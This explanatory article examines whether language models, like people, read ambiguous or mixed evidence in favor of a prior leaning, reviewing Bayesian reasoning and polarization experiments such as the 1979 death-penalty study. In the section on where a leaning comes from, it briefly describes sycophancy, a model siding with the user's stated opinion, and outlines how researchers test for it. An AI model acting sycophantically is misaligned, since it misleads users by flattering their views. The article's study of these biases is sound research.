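# Do AI systems read ambiguous evidence in favor of what they already lean toward?

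## What does it mean for a person or a language model to read evidence in favor of a leaning?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, read and remember evidence in ways that favor what one already thinks. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s. Researchers have recently begun to test for it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models produce text by predicting what comes next.

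In a typical case, two people who disagree about whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs read the same two studies. One study compares two neighboring counties across a state line and finds that the county with the higher minimum wage lost jobs. The other follows a single state before and after an increase and finds no loss. The person who expected losses praises the county comparison and complains that the other study covered only a year. The person who expected none thinks the single-state study is careful and doubts that the two counties were comparable. Both end up more confident in their original view. Two copies of one language model could show the same pattern. One copy begins its reply by saying that higher minimum wages cost jobs, and the other begins by saying that they don't. Each then discusses both studies, criticizes the one that contradicts its opening view more heavily,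 and states that view more firmly at the end.

Something seems to have gone wrong, since two studies that point in opposite directions can hardly strengthen the case for both sides. It is harder to say what, because some sensible ways of handling evidence produce much the same behavior. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities should change when evidence comes in.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

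Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this degree a credence, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Their credence before considering the evidence is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 20% is 1 to 4. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is then a single multiplication:

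posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the result of the county comparison is three times as probable if minimum wages cost jobs as if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The doubter, who starts at odds of 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or 43%. The believer moves from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or 92%. They still disagree, but both have tripled their odds that minimum wages cost jobs. Now suppose the single-state study is equally strong evidence for the other side, with a ratio of 1/3. If the two studies are independent, their ratios multiply to 1, so after reading both, the believer should be back at 80% and the doubter at 20%.

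The believer may instead have given the unwelcome study a ratio of 2/3, so that the two studies together counted for 2, and moved to odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The doubter may have marked the other study down to 1.5 and moved to 1 to 8, or 11%. Both multiplied correctly. The legal scholar Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, stresses that Bayes' rule determines only how to use a likelihood ratio, not where the ratio comes from. A person who takes it from their own prior doesn't violate the rule, but makes it impossible for good evidence to correct them. Many Bayesians also accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so starting at 80% or 20% isn't in itself an error.

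### Four things that share a name

This field uses many overlapping labels. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* lists eight besides "evaluation bias", including myside bias, congeniality bias and biased assimilation. The labels cover at least four different things, which don't deserve the same criticism.

The Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) describes an imagined friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote near the house, and then a polar bear. Believing the first report and doubting the second can be sound reasoning rather than bias, because a coyote was far more likely to begin with. Suppose each report is 1,000 times more likely if the animal is there than if it isn't. Even odds on a coyote then rise to 1,000 to 1, while million-to-one odds against a polar bear only fall to 1,000 to 1 against, so doubt is still right. Doctors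 reason this way when they consider how common a disease is before they interpret a test.

Giving priors due weight can even make a disagreement look worse. In a worked example of Kahan's, two people read a study of climate change and both assign it a likelihood ratio of 3. One person's confidence rises from 33% to 60%, and the other's from 1% to 3%. The gap between them grows from 32 points to 57, although they read the study identically.

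**Rating agreeable evidence as better** is only sometimes an error. As *Reasoning about climate change* points out, a report that clashes with much of what one knows can be a good reason to suspect the source. Suppose a source has a one-half probability of being reliable. If it is reliable, it reports the truth; if not, it is equally likely to report either answer. It reports that minimum wages don't cause job losses. The probability of that report is 1/4 if they do and 3/4 if they don't, so its likelihood ratio for job losses is 1/3, whatever the reader believed beforehand. But a believer who was 80% confident that minimum wages cause job losses should now put the source's reliability at 29%, while a doubter who was 20% confident should put it at 62%.

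The believer makes a mistake by going back and discounting the same report because its source now looks poor. With reliability at 29%, the ratio becomes 5/9. This counts the prior twice, so confidence in job losses falls to 69% when it should have fallen to 57%. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) recall in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* that Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran a famous 1979 experiment on opinions about the death penalty, identified the same mistake. They considered it reasonable to judge new evidence by old beliefs, but not to then use the result to support those same beliefs.

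**Moving further toward one's leaning.** The believer who fell to 69% was biased but still moved toward the other side. Biased rating and growing more extreme are therefore separate, and an experiment that finds one has not shown the other. Becoming surer can also be correct, since the evidence sometimes favors the side one was already on, and it is often impossible to tell from a single question whether it does. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks across many questions for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update toward the existing leaning. Its benchmark is the martingale property, by which a standard Bayesian's current probability equals the average probability they expect to hold later.

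*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of research on people, separates choosing what to read from evaluating what one has read. Someone who searches only for agreeable evidence may still weigh each item perfectly. It can also be sensible to look where one's hypothesis predicts a positive result. A doctor who suspects an infection learns a good deal by ordering the test that would come back positive if the suspicion were right. The error is treating selected evidence as a fair sample. Someone who types "minimum wage job losses" into a search engine will get studies of job losses whether or not losses are typical, so the length of the list alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

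Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, divide the process further for language models that can use a search tool. The search may not return contrary evidence, the model may not open the evidence that is returned, or the model may open it and still give the wrong answer. The reading is at fault only in the third case.

None of the four refers to a wish. Motivated reasoning, the idea that people reason toward the conclusion they want, is a claim about what causes them to read evidence as they do. In Kahan's example, party loyalty can produce both a person's prior and the weight they give to new evidence, so the weight can wrongly seem to come from the prior. The effects of wanting and believing are hard to separate in people because, as Hutmacher and colleagues note, what people want to be true is usually also what they believe. It is also unsettled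 whether language models want anything. "Leaning" here means only the side that a person or model favors before seeing the evidence at hand.

### Weak, mixed and ambiguous evidence

How easily a leaning can affect a reader's interpretation depends on the evidence. Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1. If three restaurants in one town cut staff after a wage increase, the ratio might be 1.1, and a reader should change their belief only slightly. A reader who changes it a lot has made an identifiable mistake, whichever way they leaned.

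Mixed evidence is a set of findings, some supporting a claim and some opposing it, like the two wage studies. Each finding may be strong by itself. When an experimenter makes the two sides equally good, there is again a right answer, which is to keep roughly the same view as before. Real literatures are seldom so balanced, and a person whose view shifts after reading one may simply have noticed which side had the better studies.

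Evidence is ambiguous when its weight is unclear. Suppose employment fell after the increase, but a large factory had closed in the same month. The ratio might reasonably be 3, 1, or a little less than 1, depending on how much of the fall one attributes to the factory. A reader can pick the convenient end of that range and defend the choice, so it is much harder to show that anyone has made an error. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning in people seems particularly common with ambiguous information. In practice the categories overlap, because a mixed set of studies becomes ambiguous as soon as readers have to judge the quality of each study themselves.

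### What counts as a language model's belief

All this assumes that a person or model has one degree of belief before seeing the evidence and another after. Researchers can ask a person for both, but for a language model they use three stand-ins.

One measure of a model's credence is the token probability. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it might write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In *ConfTuner* (2025), the probability of token i within a chosen group is exp(fᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over the group, where f is the score. If the group is just "Yes" and "No", with scores of 2 and 1, "Yes" gets a probability of 73%, which a researcher can take as the model's credence.

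Another is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt of this sort, in which the model sees a question and its own earlier answer and has to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Outsiders can't access the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they have to ask the model.

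He and colleagues distrust both numbers because models are often poorly calibrated. (A well-calibrated forecaster is right about 70% of the time when 70% sure.) They instead use expressed belief, the degree of confidence that the text conveys, whatever may be going on inside the model. An LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output of the first, scores the text from 0 to 1. This score comes closest to what a user would take away, but the judge's own habits can affect it, so He and colleagues compare several judges.

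The three can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability applies only to the next bit of text. After three paragraphs that end in "so the answer is", the word "Yes" may be almost certain, even if those paragraphs raised many doubts. Stated confidence is text the model writes, and training has shaped it like the rest of the model's writing. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, while calibrated token probabilities are tied more closely to being right. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which of the two looks better can depend on how they are measured, even for the same answers.

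The most capable language models, at least, seem to have leanings that can be measured. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number per case could account for a model's responses to sixteen different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models it largely could, and the probabilities they stated were fairly good readings of that number. Weaker models' responses were less consistent with one another. In both this study and Kumaran's, stated confidence is a decent guide to what a model will do, so the two results fit together better than they may seem to. For measuring a leaning, it matters more that stated confidence predicts behavior than that it is accurate, since a model can have a real leaning that is wrong.

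Smolin and Wilder also found that the number shifts as a model reasons. A belief may therefore belong more to the model at one point in a conversation, or to a character it is playing, than to the model itself. Much of the shifting happens in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. He et al. treat the very beginning of the output as the prior and the end as the posterior, much like comparing a person's first reaction with their considered view.

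### Where a leaning comes from

A model's leaning can come from its training, in which case it is present in every conversation. Developers first train a model to predict a very large amount of text, and claims common in that text tend to reappear in the model's answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, can strengthen or reverse these tendencies. So can preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind.

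A leaning can also come from the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. For example, a prompt may tell the model to answer as a conservative voter or a defense lawyer. Such a leaning lasts only as long as the instruction does. A one-sided reading may be what the user wants, since a defense lawyer is supposed to focus on the weak points of the prosecution's evidence, but it is an error when the task is to find out what is true.

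A leaning can also come from the model's own earlier output. A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. Once its opening sentence has taken a side, the rest of the reply has to continue from that sentence. This can matter even when training left no preference on the subject and the prompt assigned none. Many systems also add passages found by a search tool to the prompt. These retrieved documents supply evidence, which may contradict a leaning from training, the prompt or the model's earlier output.

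Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, is a different fault, though it can produce the same sentences. One way to tell them apart is to keep the studies fixed and change only the user's stated opinion. A sycophantic model will change sides with the user, while a model with its own leaning will not. Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in models as amplifying the framing or presuppositions of the user's prompt, which is mostly sycophancy.

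Some cases are borderline. Xiao and Yu study both hypotheses that a user plants and hypotheses that the model produces itself. A model might accept a user's wrong guess in its first sentence, then explain away the documents that contradict it in the rest of its reply. In that case, the user supplied the leaning and the model's own earlier output sustained it.

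## Do people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence?

Students in a Stanford University experiment in the 1970s reportedly responded like the two readers of minimum-wage studies who each came away surer of their own side. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same pair of studies, one on each side. They reported biased assimilation, meaning that the students readily accepted evidence they agreed with and discounted opposing evidence of equal quality. They also reported attitude polarization, in which opposed people each become more extreme after seeing the same evidence. Biased assimilation has held up well in later experiments, but attitude polarization has mostly disappeared when researchers measured it more carefully.

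### The 1979 experiment

The researchers first surveyed 151 undergraduates in class, asking whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research backed them up. They then chose 48 students with strong and consistent views, 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Guess and Coppock (2018) later repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and describe the original procedure in their online appendix.

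Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates in states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighboring states with and without it. For half of the students, the before-and-after study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the neighboring-states study found the opposite. For the other half, the results were reversed, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the overall pattern.

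Each student first read a card giving only a study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and what critics had said about it. Next, they rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained these ratings in writing, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps for the study on the other side.

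The criticisms gave students reasons to doubt the studies but fell far short of refuting them. One study summary in Guess and Coppock's version, which kept the original wording, reports that in eight of ten pairs of neighboring states, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers reply that they tried another set of pairs and got the same result in seven of ten. A reader inclined to doubt the study can remember the objection without the reply.

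Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the anti-deterrence study by 3.1 points, while opponents rated it as worse by 1.8 points. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern, with gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.2 among opponents. Opponents showed biased assimilation even though they didn't rate their own side's study favorably. They gave the anti-deterrence study −0.3 for its conduct and the pro-deterrence study −2.1.

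By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But right after seeing only a study's result, both sides reported moving toward the view it supported. Supporters, for example, reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty when they learned that a study had found no deterrence. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported a move of 0.7 points in favor.

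That response is odd because a student who dismisses a study entirely gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their view. These students reported that, on reflection, a study against their side had strengthened their original view. Some such shifts may be defensible, and *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) uses a formal model to examine when Bayesian learning could produce them. The students' views also may not have changed, despite what they reported.

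### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing measurements taken before and after the reading. The two methods can give different answers. Someone who already favors the death penalty as strongly as the questionnaire allows can tick the same box both times but may still say that the studies left them more in favor, perhaps because they have just been finding fault with the other side.

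Across four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, measured attitude change both by asking people whether their views had changed and by comparing their answers before and after reading the evidence. Biased assimilation was substantial and was associated with reported attitude change. On the death penalty, people again reported becoming more extreme, especially if their views were extreme to begin with, but the before-and-after comparison showed no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not report becoming more extreme.

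The self-reports may have been wrong in more than one way. *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence* (Barber, 2012), a review of this research, reports that Miller's participants rated their attitudes on a scale from −50 to 50. Those with extreme views generally said they had become more extreme, but their ratings showed no such shift. Moderates said they had become less extreme, but their ratings had become slightly more extreme. Miller and colleagues also expected participants who reported becoming more extreme to write especially strong essays for their side afterward, but those participants didn't.

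Taber and Lodge (2006) point out in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that comparing answers has its own problems. A supporter who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale cannot move any higher. People picked for their extreme answers will also tend to give slightly milder ones the next time because some of the extremity was chance, an effect called regression to the mean. Both problems could hide real polarization among the strongly committed, who are the people most likely to show it if the theory is right.

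Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argue that researchers had failed to distinguish two kinds of change. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao consider genuine polarization. Others start out neutral and reach a moderate position, which is better described as working out what they think. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarization was "real but infrequent" after people examined mixed evidence.

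This seems to conflict with Guess and Coppock's appendix, where they list Kuhn and Lao's study among the replications of the 1979 experiment but state that no replication with a direct measure of change has found polarization. The most likely explanation is that the two pairs of researchers mean different things by "polarization". A few individuals can become more extreme while the average supporter and the average opponent don't change. If so, Guess and Coppock are right about averages, but their statement is too strong as a claim about everyone. Counting individuals can also mislead, because some people will give a more extreme answer the second time regardless of what they read in between.

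### The missing control group

A more basic flaw in the 1979 experiment was that it had no control group. All 48 students read mixed evidence, so even if their views had moved further apart, something other than the evidence might have been the cause.

One possible explanation is that thinking about a topic makes people's views more extreme. Barber describes a 1975 experiment by Tesser and Cowan in which people read a few adjectives about a stranger and said how much they liked the person. Some then spent 90 seconds thinking about the stranger, while others answered unrelated questions. Those who thought about the stranger ended up with stronger likes and dislikes, though they had learned nothing new. Kuhn and Lao likewise concluded that people in mixed-evidence experiments change their views because they engage with the topic, rather than because they see new evidence.

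Harton and Latané reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1997, in work that Barber also reviews. They measured attitudes on issues such as school vouchers before and after, and included a group that only rated the issues twice. Reading mixed evidence made attitudes more extreme, but thinking without reading did not. This is an exception to the run of negative results. However, the effect was larger on issues that people had initially considered less important, which looks more like Kuhn and Lao's neutral people working out a position than like committed opponents becoming more extreme.

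Guess and Coppock dealt with the problem by randomly assigning what each person read. The effect of favorable evidence on a person is how much they would support a policy after reading it, minus how much they would support it after reading nothing relevant. A negative effect would mean the evidence had made the person less favorable, which Guess and Coppock call backlash. For unfavorable evidence, backlash would be a positive effect. Nobody can observe one person in both conditions, so Guess and Coppock compared the averages of randomly formed groups, separately for people who had started out on each side.

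Guess and Coppock ran their first experiment in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. One group saw no evidence. The other two saw graphs from an invented study. In one group's graphs, states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, and in the other's they had more. On a combined measure of several policy questions, the graphs made no detectable difference to either side. On a single question about stricter gun laws, the graphs showing more deaths and assaults reduced support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favored such laws. Among people who had opposed them, support fell by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The clearest shift was therefore among gun-control supporters, who moved against their own side, though Guess and Coppock had not planned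 this analysis in advance.

The second experiment, on the minimum wage, recruited 1,170 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Most of them watched two persuasive videos, either both for an increase, both against, or one of each. A small comparison group watched videos about dull details of state wage laws. Everyone then said what the federal minimum should be. Compared with one video from each side, two favorable videos raised the figure by $1.40 among people who had wanted a high minimum wage and by $0.60 among those who had wanted a low one. Two unfavorable videos lowered it by $1.70 and $0.70. So people who had wanted a high minimum moved a long way in response to evidence against their view.

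For their third experiment, Guess and Coppock used the 1979 death penalty materials. They recruited 287 supporters and 396 opponents, also through Mechanical Turk, and gave each person two reports. Each report concluded that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no clear pattern. Replacing two unfavorable reports with two favorable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, almost equally for supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents.

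Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The one exception was tiny. In the two experiments with a follow-up survey, the changes had shrunk somewhat but were still there at least ten days later. Coppock (2016) found the same pattern of small moves toward the evidence in 20 survey experiments, whatever people initially believed.

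### The same experiment, run again

One of the six groups in the death-penalty experiment read the same material as the Stanford students, one report on each side. With this group of 118 people, 50 supporters and 68 opponents, Guess and Coppock replicated the original study. They asked the same questions, including how much people's views had changed, and got the same results.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
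|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted the pro-deterrence study seemed | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| How much more convincing it seemed | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Self-reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

People reported larger changes in their views than in 1979, which Guess and Coppock suspect is partly because they answered with an online slider instead of a pen. Guess and Coppock therefore accept that the result replicates, but they disagree with Lord and colleagues about what it shows. When they compared the same 118 people's answers from before and after the reading, they got a different result. They argue that neither the reported changes nor the before-and-after comparison can show what the evidence did, because everyone in the group had read the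 same thing.

The dose experiments don't quite settle that either, because people could move toward each one-sided pair of reports and still drift apart after a mixed pair, compared with people who had read nothing. But the regression tables in Guess and Coppock's paper show both sides moving in the same direction after mixed evidence. Supporters who read the mixed pair on the death penalty ended up about 0.3 points more inclined to believe in deterrence than supporters who read two inconclusive reports. The difference was also about 0.3 points for opponents, and only the difference for opponents was statistically significant. In the minimum-wage experiment, mixed videos raised the preferred wage by $0.49 among people who had initially preferred a high one and $0.60 among people who had initially preferred a low one, compared with the irrelevant videos.

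Some questions remain open. Only 93 people watched the irrelevant videos, and the death-penalty experiment had no group that read nothing. One of the four mixed sets of videos also left opinions more spread out than the irrelevant videos did. Polarization could explain that, but so could everyone moving in the right direction by different amounts. Averages also can't rule out that a few people became more extreme.

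### Stronger arguments and stronger feelings

Taber and Lodge thought polarization was so hard to find because the arguments in most experiments were too tame to provoke anyone. For their own two experiments, with 126 and 136 political science students, they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of parties and campaigning groups such as the National Rifle Association. They instructed the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others.

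The students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. This was clearest among those who knew most about politics and those who felt most strongly, and mostly weak or absent among the rest. These two groups also spent about 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to list their thoughts, they listed more about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of those thoughts were critical. Knowing more seems to have helped people find objections. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had reported the same pattern, in which people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried more often to refute them and rated them lower.

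Taber and Lodge then tested directly for polarization by comparing students' answers to six attitude questions before and after the task. They fitted a line predicting each student's later attitude from the earlier one. A slope above 1 would mean that differences between students grew. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so two students who began 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically have ended about 0.51 apart. Students whose ratings were most biased also polarized, but those with more balanced ratings didn't.

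This is some of the best evidence that mixed arguments can polarize people, because it doesn't rely on people's own reports of how their views changed. But Taber and Lodge had no group that read nothing, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending several minutes arguing back. Guess and Coppock found no backlash among people with extreme attitudes or among partisans. Both results can be true. A student might come to hold a view more strongly while answering the National Rifle Association, but still have ended up a little less sure of it if more of the arguments had come from that side.

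Most other results on backlash also show no such effect, but some do. Wood and Porter, cited in Guess and Coppock's review of earlier work, ran 36 versions of a well-known experiment on correcting political falsehoods and found that the correction backfired in only one. But Nyhan and Reifler, who ran the original experiment, found with colleagues that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were wary of vaccination less willing to get vaccinated, and they later found the same effect again.

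One remaining objection is that many participants in these experiments don't care much about the subject. In *The Fairest Test*, the political scientist Velez argues that theories of motivated reasoning are about attitudes strong enough to defend, and that when everyone gets the same materials, some people will have no such attitude toward the subject. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked people which issues mattered most to them and had GPT-3, an early large language model, write counterarguments to each person's position. According to Wippell, in *What Drives Polarization*, they found that people's responses depended on both the subject of the argument and how it was made. Hostile exchanges may therefore still polarize people. Guess and Coppock, whose own materials were mostly sober reports and explanatory videos, also thought this possible.

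The evidence on ratings is more consistent. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three recent experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic affected their judgment of an argument more than its quality did. The reason is less certain. Taber and Lodge attribute the bias to feelings that arise before conscious thought about the subject, but they measured their students' attitudes instead of creating them, so they can't separate what the students wanted from what they already believed.

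### What a fair test of a language model needs

Studies consistently find that people rate evidence more favorably when it supports their view, but they rarely find that people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Researchers therefore have to measure a language model's ratings of evidence separately from its beliefs. To measure beliefs, they should ask the same question before and after the model reads the evidence. Asking the model how far it has changed its mind would repeat the 1979 study's mistake, since a model can easily write that a study has strengthened its view when the probability it gives has not changed. The model also needs to lean toward one answer without being nearly certain, because a model that starts at 99% can hardly become more extreme.

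The evidence should range from two favorable studies, to one favorable and one unfavorable, to two unfavorable. Researchers should swap which method produced which result and vary the order of the studies, as Lord and colleagues did. Some runs should contain no evidence, or irrelevant text of the same length. Others should have the model reason about the question without reading anything, since its own earlier output may be enough to make it more confident.

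Researchers have begun to use designs of this kind on models. Unlike psychologists, they can start the same subject afresh in every condition, so they can observe both Y(pos) and Y(control) for a single model. The model's answers will vary somewhat from run to run, so each condition needs enough repetitions to average that out. But if a model becomes more extreme after mixed evidence, researchers can establish this for that particular model, which Guess and Coppock could not do for any of their participants.

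## Can the same evidence rationally drive two people further apart?

Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can read the same studies and end up further apart, each surer of their own side. This happens only if they also disagree about something else, such as whether the experts on the subject are right. Even without that further disagreement, any Bayesian who leans toward one side will tend to rate a study lower when it contradicts that side.

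Gerber and Green give the example of a manager who has reviewed an employee's work over the past year, spoken to a dozen co-workers, and concluded that the employee is performing poorly. One last co-worker then calls the employee very capable. The manager had no prior reason to trust this person less than the other twelve. But it is now more likely that this co-worker is a poor judge, or happened to see the employee on a good day, than that everyone else was wrong. If a psychologist asked the manager to rate all thirteen reports, the manager would give the lowest rating to the one that disagreed.

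The manager should still think slightly better of the employee than before. Gerber and Green show why with a model in which a person's belief about some quantity is a bell curve. Its center, μ, is their best guess, and its standard deviation, σ₀, is how uncertain they are. A study then reports a figure x, with an uncertainty of σ₁. Bayes' rule gives:

new guess = μ + (x − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Suppose a reader thinks a higher minimum wage eliminates 10 jobs per thousand, with a standard deviation of 2. A study with a standard deviation of 4 finds no losses. The reader's variance is 4/20 of the combined variance, so their estimate should move a fifth of the way toward the study's, to 8. Their new standard deviation is about 1.8, so the study's figure is more than four standard deviations from their new estimate. They can fairly call the study unconvincing, but they have still moved toward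 it. A second reader who started at 5, with the same uncertainty, would move to 4, so the gap between the two readers would shrink from 5 to 4.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example, a source was equally likely to report the truth or the result of a coin flip. After it reported that minimum wages cost no jobs, a reader who had been 80% confident that they do put the probability that the source was reliable at 29%. Suppose the source was a study, and a second study of the same kind does find losses. The probability that the second study is reliable and the reader is right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability that it is a coin flip that came up "losses" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Taken by itself, the second study therefore has a 0.40/0.65, or 62%, probability of being reliable.

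The reader thus rates the agreeable study more than twice as likely to be reliable. But the two studies have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, which multiply to 1, so a reader who sees one of each is still 80% confident. Seeing both studies pushes their ratings further apart, because two studies that contradict each other can't both be reliable. The reader now gives the agreeable one a 53% chance of being reliable and the disagreeable one 13%. A doubter who started at 20% would swap the two ratings and also stay at 20%. The two people would disagree sharply about which study was reliable, though neither had changed their view or made a mistake.

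This makes it hard to interpret the lopsided ratings that Lord and colleagues collected in 1979 and that later experiments have found again. Some gap in ratings is correct, but whether the students' gap was too large depends on how reliable they took such studies to be, and ratings on a scale from −8 to 8 don't translate into probabilities. Gerber and Green conclude that only studies of how beliefs change can show a departure from Bayes' rule, and they expect Bayesians to polarize only in unusual circumstances.

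### A disagreement about something else

*Belief polarization is not always irrational*, by the cognitive scientists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), examines how unusual the circumstances are in which the same evidence can rationally drive two people further apart. It starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which a person's belief rises if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, whatever they believed before. Two people who assign the same ratio must therefore move in the same direction. On a yes-or-no question, this means they can neither meet in the middle nor move away from each other in opposite directions.

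So people who move in opposite directions must have assigned different ratios, and both can be reasonable in doing so. Jern and colleagues imagine that Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

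Two people could easily reach different conclusions if they could differ about anything, so Jern and colleagues limit what they can disagree on. The researchers describe a situation with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The two people must agree on the arrows and the tables. They may differ only in their initial beliefs about the causes that no arrow leads to.

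The simplest network has one arrow, from the hypothesis to the data. Jern and colleagues add a third variable in every way that keeps the three connected and leaves the data at the end, which makes eight networks altogether. In five of them, every path from a starting point to the data runs through the hypothesis. Once the two people know whether the hypothesis is true, they expect the same data, whatever else they disagree about. They therefore share a likelihood ratio and can only move in the same direction. In the other three networks, some path reaches the data without going through the hypothesis. In the chess game, for example, who is playing white affects the data by such a path. These three networks allow people to move either apart or toward each other.

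### The death-penalty network

Jern and colleagues use one of these three networks to offer a possible explanation for the 1979 results. In this network, a study's result depends on whether the death penalty deters murder and whether the expert consensus is that it does. A study gives the correct answer 90% of the time when the experts are right, but only 50% of the time when they are wrong, because researchers are biased toward the consensus. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. Bob is 20% confident that it deters murder but thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts believe it does. Both then read one study on each side.

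If the experts are right, the probability of getting these two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So Alice and Bob both take the contradictory studies as evidence that the experts are wrong. But Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, so if they are wrong, she is probably right. If the death penalty deters murder, she expects the pair of studies with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218. If it doesn't, she expects them with probability 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her confidence that the death penalty deters murder from 80% to 88%. Bob's ratio is the inverse, about 0.56, which lowers his confidence from 20% to 12%.

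The result depends heavily on what each of them thinks about the experts. If Alice instead thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts agree with her, contradictory studies make it more likely that she and the experts are both wrong, and her confidence falls to 69%. Jern and colleagues don't report this case. The 69% figure and those for the halfway point are new calculations from their probabilities.

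| | Chance that experts believe in deterrence | Belief in deterrence at the start | After the study against it | After both studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 80% | 67% | 88% |
| Bob | 80% | 20% | 7% | 12% |
| Alice, if she expects experts to agree with her | 80% | 80% | 55% | 69% |

If Bob also thought the experts were on his side, he would rise to 31%, and the same two studies would bring the pair closer together.

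The 1979 students probably resembled the last row more than the first, because Lord and colleagues chose students who had said in advance that the research supported their view. Believing that the research supports your view isn't quite the same as believing that the experts do, but few people can have believed one and not the other. The halfway figures also fit only part of the data. In the model, a study against the death penalty lowers everyone's belief in deterrence, whichever study comes first. But in the experiment, supporters who read that study second became slightly more convinced after reading it. Jern and colleagues point out that this may have been noise, since Lord and colleagues didn't report how much the answers varied.

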